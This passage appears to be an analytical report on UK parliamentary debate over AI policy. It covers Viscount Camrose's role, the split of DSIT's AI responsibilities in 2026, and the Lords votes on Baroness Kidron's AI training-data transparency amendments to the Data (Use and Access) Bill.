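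This answer was clearer than those ministers had given to many of Camrose's questions, and the strategy is reasonable for a country that cannot afford to make everything itself. But the five priorities cover much of the AI industry, and leverage takes years to build, while a hospital that relies on an American model would need a replacement as soon as the model was withdrawn. The minister did not say which public services should be able to keep working if that happened, and promised only to look into Tarassenko's proposal and write to him.

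### Who runs AI policy after DSIT

Peers questioned the abolition of DSIT on 21 July 2026, the day after Burnham's government announced it. Clement-Jones had tabled a private notice question about the AI institute, the sovereign AI fund and other bodies about to move (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026). In a question listed in the index of UK Parliament sessions, Camrose asked who was now responsible for AI policy and what a new AI taskforce would do. He acknowledged that an AI minister in the Cabinet would give the subject more prominence.

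Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent answered for the Government. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reports that she argued science and technology should not be "an isolated issue" and that the new structure would be more coherent. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Tarassenko worried about the disruption. He expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". In response, Anderson pointed to the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who would attend Cabinet.

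A government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gave a fuller answer to the question of ownership on 22 July. Together with Anderson's replies, it divided DSIT's main AI work as follows:

| New home | Responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | The Sovereign AI Unit, research funding |
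| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | The Government Digital Service, online safety |

The taskforce, based in the prime minister's office, would drive the overall strategy. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Vallance, the minister who had answered many of Camrose's earlier questions, as the taskforce's chair. Responsibility for overall strategy was therefore clear on paper, but Narayan was to serve in both the prime minister's office and the business department. Two weeks after the abolition, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, the Government had still not announced which minister would be responsible for what.

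The split also affected the public service transformation that Camrose had asked about in June 2025. The Cabinet Office would now lead on bringing AI into the Civil Service, while the Government Digital Service, which modernises the systems AI would have to work with, went to the culture department. Kyle had combined the two kinds of work in DSIT in 2024 so that departments would adopt technology faster.

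## Amendments and votes on the Data (Use and Access) Bill

Camrose used the Data (Use and Access) Bill to propose AI law of his own, and had to decide how to vote on other peers' proposals. He started with the five principles from the White Paper he had defended as a minister.

### Five principles for automated decisions

Clause 80 of the bill covered decisions that computers make about people without meaningful human involvement, such as refusing a loan. On 19 November 2024, in the first general debate on the bill, Camrose said he might amend the clause to require those using AI for such decisions to have "due regard" for the five principles. He saw this as a way to get "principles-driven AI" into a critical bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 15 Viscount Camrose contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act*. He was also keen to explore a similar suggestion from Lord Stevenson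 of Balmacara, a Labour peer, based on the Bletchley principles.

Amendment 26, which he took to a vote on 21 January 2025, went further than the duty on regulators he had planned in office, because it applied the principles directly to automated decisions. But UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that the amendment put the duty on "the AI programme", whereas in November he had spoken of the people using it. Software cannot owe a legal duty, so a court would have had to work out who had to comply. Many of the principles also overlapped with data protection law, which already requires organisations to handle personal data fairly, transparently and securely.

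Peers rejected the amendment by 112 votes to 79. All 70 Conservatives who took part, including Camrose, voted for it, and 109 of the votes against came from Labour. No Liberal Democrats voted. A week later, 54 of them voted on a different amendment; 54 more votes in favour would have passed Camrose's.

### Kidron's amendments and the consultation

On 28 January, the Liberal Democrats voted with Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and former film director. She had tabled amendments that would require ministers to make regulations on AI and copyright. The amendments were meant to let creators find out which web crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites, were taking their work, and what material AI developers had used.

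The Government was already consulting on a different approach. It preferred a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy protected works for computer analysis without a licence unless the owners reserved their rights. Lord Vallance told peers that he agreed with the spirit of Kidron's amendments but that it was too early to commit to specific solutions. He also said that developers do not get all their training data from web crawling, and that the amendments might burden small businesses too heavily.

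Camrose said his party was sympathetic to Kidron's arguments, but that the consultation was "in mid-flight" and peers had to let it proceed. He said the Conservatives would return to the issue if the Government's approach proved unsatisfactory. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, said he was baffled that the official opposition was not supporting Kidron.

Peers voted for Kidron by 145 to 126. Formally, the vote was on Amendment 44A, a supporting provision that would have required the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to report on how well the office enforced the new rules. UK Parliament's division list shows that 22 Conservatives, including Baroness Stowell and Lord Holmes, voted for it and none voted against. Without their votes, Kidron would have lost by three. Camrose did not vote, almost certainly by choice, since he had spoken in the debate and was still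 speaking on the bill late that evening.

His own proposal was Amendment 75, on digital watermarks, which are machine-readable marks in a file that identify it as protected. He compared them to putting "red dye in the water" and thought they might also let creators opt out automatically, with much less paperwork. In the same day's debate, he suggested them as a more proportionate alternative to a levy on private copying, which he feared would make honest customers pay twice.

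Camrose offered not to move Amendment 75 if Vallance promised a plan for a watermarking standard. He also hoped for a timeline and a commitment to work with other countries. Vallance said the Government would actively support new standards, including for watermarks, but gave no timeline. This seems to have satisfied Camrose, who said two days later that he was pleased ministers would consider such standards in their response to the consultation. The amendment did not become part of the bill.

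### Whether anyone could enforce the rules

Camrose argued for watermarks because copyright owners can enforce their rights only if they know that someone has infringed them. On 28 January, and again in a debate on the creative industries two days later, he said that the size and international spread of AI training made it very hard to tell whether a developer had used a particular work, and in which country.

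A novelist who suspects that a chatbot's developer copied her book needs to know whether and where it did so, because she cannot sue without evidence of copying and UK copyright law generally covers only copying done in the UK. Camrose pointed out that a determined developer could train its model in any country it chose, an argument similar to one he had made about AI safety rules. He also doubted that a laboratory building a very large model would take care to tell every owner. He feared that an unenforceable law would do harm by giving people false confidence and eventually destroying their trust in AI.

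He therefore set three tests for the Government's policy (Parallel Parliament, *Creative Industries*, 2025). The policy had to protect creative work from unlawful exploitation, let AI laboratories keep innovating (preferably in Britain), and be enforceable. He worried that the first two aims were becoming a zero-sum contest, and asked ministers to give all three equal weight.

Kidron's amendments, however, were meant to supply the information Camrose said was missing. If developers had to disclose what they had used, owners would no longer need to guess. Clement-Jones later told peers that "what you cannot see, you cannot enforce", which is close to Camrose's premise. He also wanted the rules to cover any developer that sold its product in Britain, wherever it did the training. Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher, rejected the technology companies' claim that such transparency was technically impossible,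 calling it unsupported by evidence and deliberately misleading (Parallel Parliament (2025)).

This reply answers Camrose's first question well but his second less well. The two later versions of Kidron's duty, in May, would have applied to any AI service with a significant number of British users, but neither required developers to say where they had trained their models. A copyright owner who learned that the copying had taken place abroad might still have no claim in a British court, though she would at least know whom to approach for a licence.

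Watermarks can warn a crawler that a work is protected, but their bigger weakness is that a developer willing to ignore copyright can ignore or remove them. They also don't protect copies that developers have already collected. Watermarks would therefore work best alongside a duty to disclose, and Camrose's argument about enforcement was a good reason to support Kidron. His only real argument for withholding support in January was the consultation.

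On 27 February, after the consultation had closed, Viscount Camrose asked Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a technology minister, whether she agreed that watermarks would be a key part of the solution. Companies were bringing several competing watermarking systems to market, and he asked whether the Government welcomed this or should pursue a single standard (Parallel Parliament's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2025)).

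### Voting with Kidron on 12 May

The Commons removed Kidron's clauses and added a requirement for the Government to report on copyright and AI. When the bill returned to the Lords on 12 May, Camrose welcomed the report as a first step and proposed Amendment 46A to widen it. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *36 Viscount Camrose debates involving the Department for Business and Trade*. The amendment would have required the report to also consider the use of British creators' work by crawlers and AI systems abroad, and whether to establish a digital watermark for identifying licensed content. These were the two questions he had raised in January. The amendment would not have placed any duty on developers.

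Kidron called Amendment 46A sensible. Camrose said twice that he would put it to a vote, but he did not. The second vote of the day was on the definition of scientific research (UK Parliament) and the third was on Kidron's amendment. Camrose forced the fourth, on an unrelated amendment about how public bodies record people's sex, and won it by 164 to 152 (UK Parliament). The Government later adopted part of Amendment 46A. On 2 June the minister extended the Government's report to models trained overseas and credited Camrose, among others, with the idea, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

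Kidron's new proposal, Amendment 49B, was much stronger. It would have required the Government to draw up regulations within 12 months making developers publish information about their training data, name their crawlers and give owners a way to identify every work of theirs that a model had used. The regulations would have included powers to investigate and fine. They could have applied more lightly to small companies, which partly met Vallance's objection in January.

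Camrose said his party was "delighted to support" Kidron's amendment, particularly because of its provisions for small businesses. He later said the Conservatives had worked closely with her on the wording. This time he voted for the amendment, along with Lord True, the Conservative leader in the Lords, and Baroness Williams of Trafford, the chief whip. Without Conservative votes, it would have failed by 116 to 125.

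| Date (2025) | Kidron's proposal | For–against | Conservatives for–against | Camrose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Regulations on crawlers and training data | 145–126 | 22–0 | Did not vote |
| 12 May | Regulations within 12 months, with fines | 272–125 | 156–0 | For |
| 19 May | Regulations after the Government's report | 289–118 | 123–0 | Did not vote |
| 2 June | A draft bill after the report | 242–116 | 95–1 | Did not vote |
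| 4 June | Insisting on the draft bill | 221–116 | 83–0 | Did not vote |

### Stepping back from ping-pong

MPs rejected Amendment 49B on 14 May by 294 votes to 168, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025). Kidron proposed a softer version five days later. It would have given ministers six months after publishing their report to draft the regulations, and let them decide how to enforce them. Jones replied that acting early on transparency would make it harder to settle the rest of the copyright policy.

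Camrose still agreed with Kidron about the problem. He said the Government had "intransigently refused to act" and would regret it, and he asked for a timetable and quicker regulatory clarity. But he told peers that a responsible opposition had to be careful about challenging the elected House, and that there came a point when "His Majesty's Government must be carried on". He did not vote, and neither did True or Williams, but his front-bench colleague Lord Markham voted with Kidron (UK Parliament).

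The Commons rejected this version too, on the formal ground that it would involve public spending. On 2 June Kidron narrowed her request again, to a ministerial statement on the scale of copyright infringement and a draft bill on transparency within three months of the report. Camrose urged ministers to accept this as "a pathway toward resolving the problem". In the same speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), he said his party could not take part in any more protracted ping-pong. Baroness Wyld was the only Conservative to vote against Kidron in any of the five divisions (UK Parliament).

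By 4 June the Commons had refused again, and Kidron asked peers to insist on the draft bill. A bill normally fails if each House insists on its own position and neither offers an alternative, so some peers worried about losing the Data Bill. Clement-Jones argued that the vote would not "collapse" the Data Bill, because it would return to the Commons and the Government could choose what to do next. Lord Wallace of Tankerness, another Liberal Democrat, asked the minister to confirm this (Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Kennedy of Southwark contributions*).

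Camrose was more worried about delay. He said the uncertainty was hurting creators, AI laboratories and everyone waiting for the bill's other provisions, many of which the Conservatives had first proposed in government. He called ministers' handling of the matter "reprehensible". Kidron won again, with 83 Conservative votes (UK Parliament).

Kidron did not vote on 11 June. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a crossbencher, proposed instead to amend copyright law to make developers without a licence identify the works they had used and how they had obtained them. Camrose called this "very inventive" and said he understood why Berkeley had moved it, but repeated that the two Houses should avoid protracted disagreement. Lord Forsyth of Drumlean, a Conservative, told peers that the party had whipped its members not to challenge the Commons "over and again". He said he would support Berkeley anyway because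 ministers had shown the Lords no respect (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The bill became law that month without a transparency duty.

### Whether the Conservative line changed

The opposition's policy changed between January and May. In January Camrose wanted to wait for the consultation, but in May he voted for a duty on developers while officials were still working through the consultation's 11,500 responses. On 12 May he said that the party had been concerned about the drafting of Kidron's earlier amendment, which may be true, though he had not mentioned drafting when he declined to support her in January. He had, however, left open the possibility of changing his mind if the Government disappointed him.

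After 12 May the front bench kept the same policy but stopped voting for it. Camrose's reason was constitutional, and many peers share the view that an unelected House should eventually give way. But he stopped early, after backing Kidron in only one round of ping-pong. Clement-Jones pointed out that peers had sent a health bill back about three times in 2001 and won compromises. He also said that Labour had not promised this bill in its manifesto, so the convention that protects manifesto bills in the Lords did not apply.

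The front bench's absence did not cause Kidron to lose any votes in the Lords. She would have won on 19 May, 2 June and 4 June without a single Conservative. It may have weakened her position with ministers, who knew from 19 May that the largest opposition party would not hold up the bill. The later rounds still produced concessions. On 19 May Jones was promising the Government's report within 12 months, but by 11 June she was promising it within nine, with more topics and a separate progress statement.

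### What the Act left to later

The Act requires the Government to publish proposals on copyright and AI, with an economic impact assessment, but it places no new duty on AI developers. On 11 June the minister said the proposals would cover transparency, enforcement and payment for creators, and promised a working group of parliamentarians to help develop them (Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments* (2025)). She also expected any comprehensive AI law to deal with the creative industries, so part of the Government's response depends on a bill it has not yet introduced.

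Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* quotes Kyle telling MPs on 22 May that he had once believed an opt-out, the ministers' original plan, could bring the two sides together but now accepted that it could not.

The Government's report was due by 18 March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright*. On 6 March, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee told the Government to rule out a commercial text and data mining exception with an opt-out. The committee wanted developers to license the works they use and to disclose their training data in more detail than the summaries the EU requires (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026)). The amendment Camrose voted for in May 2025 would have required at least as much disclosure, enough for owners to identify each of their works that a developer had used.
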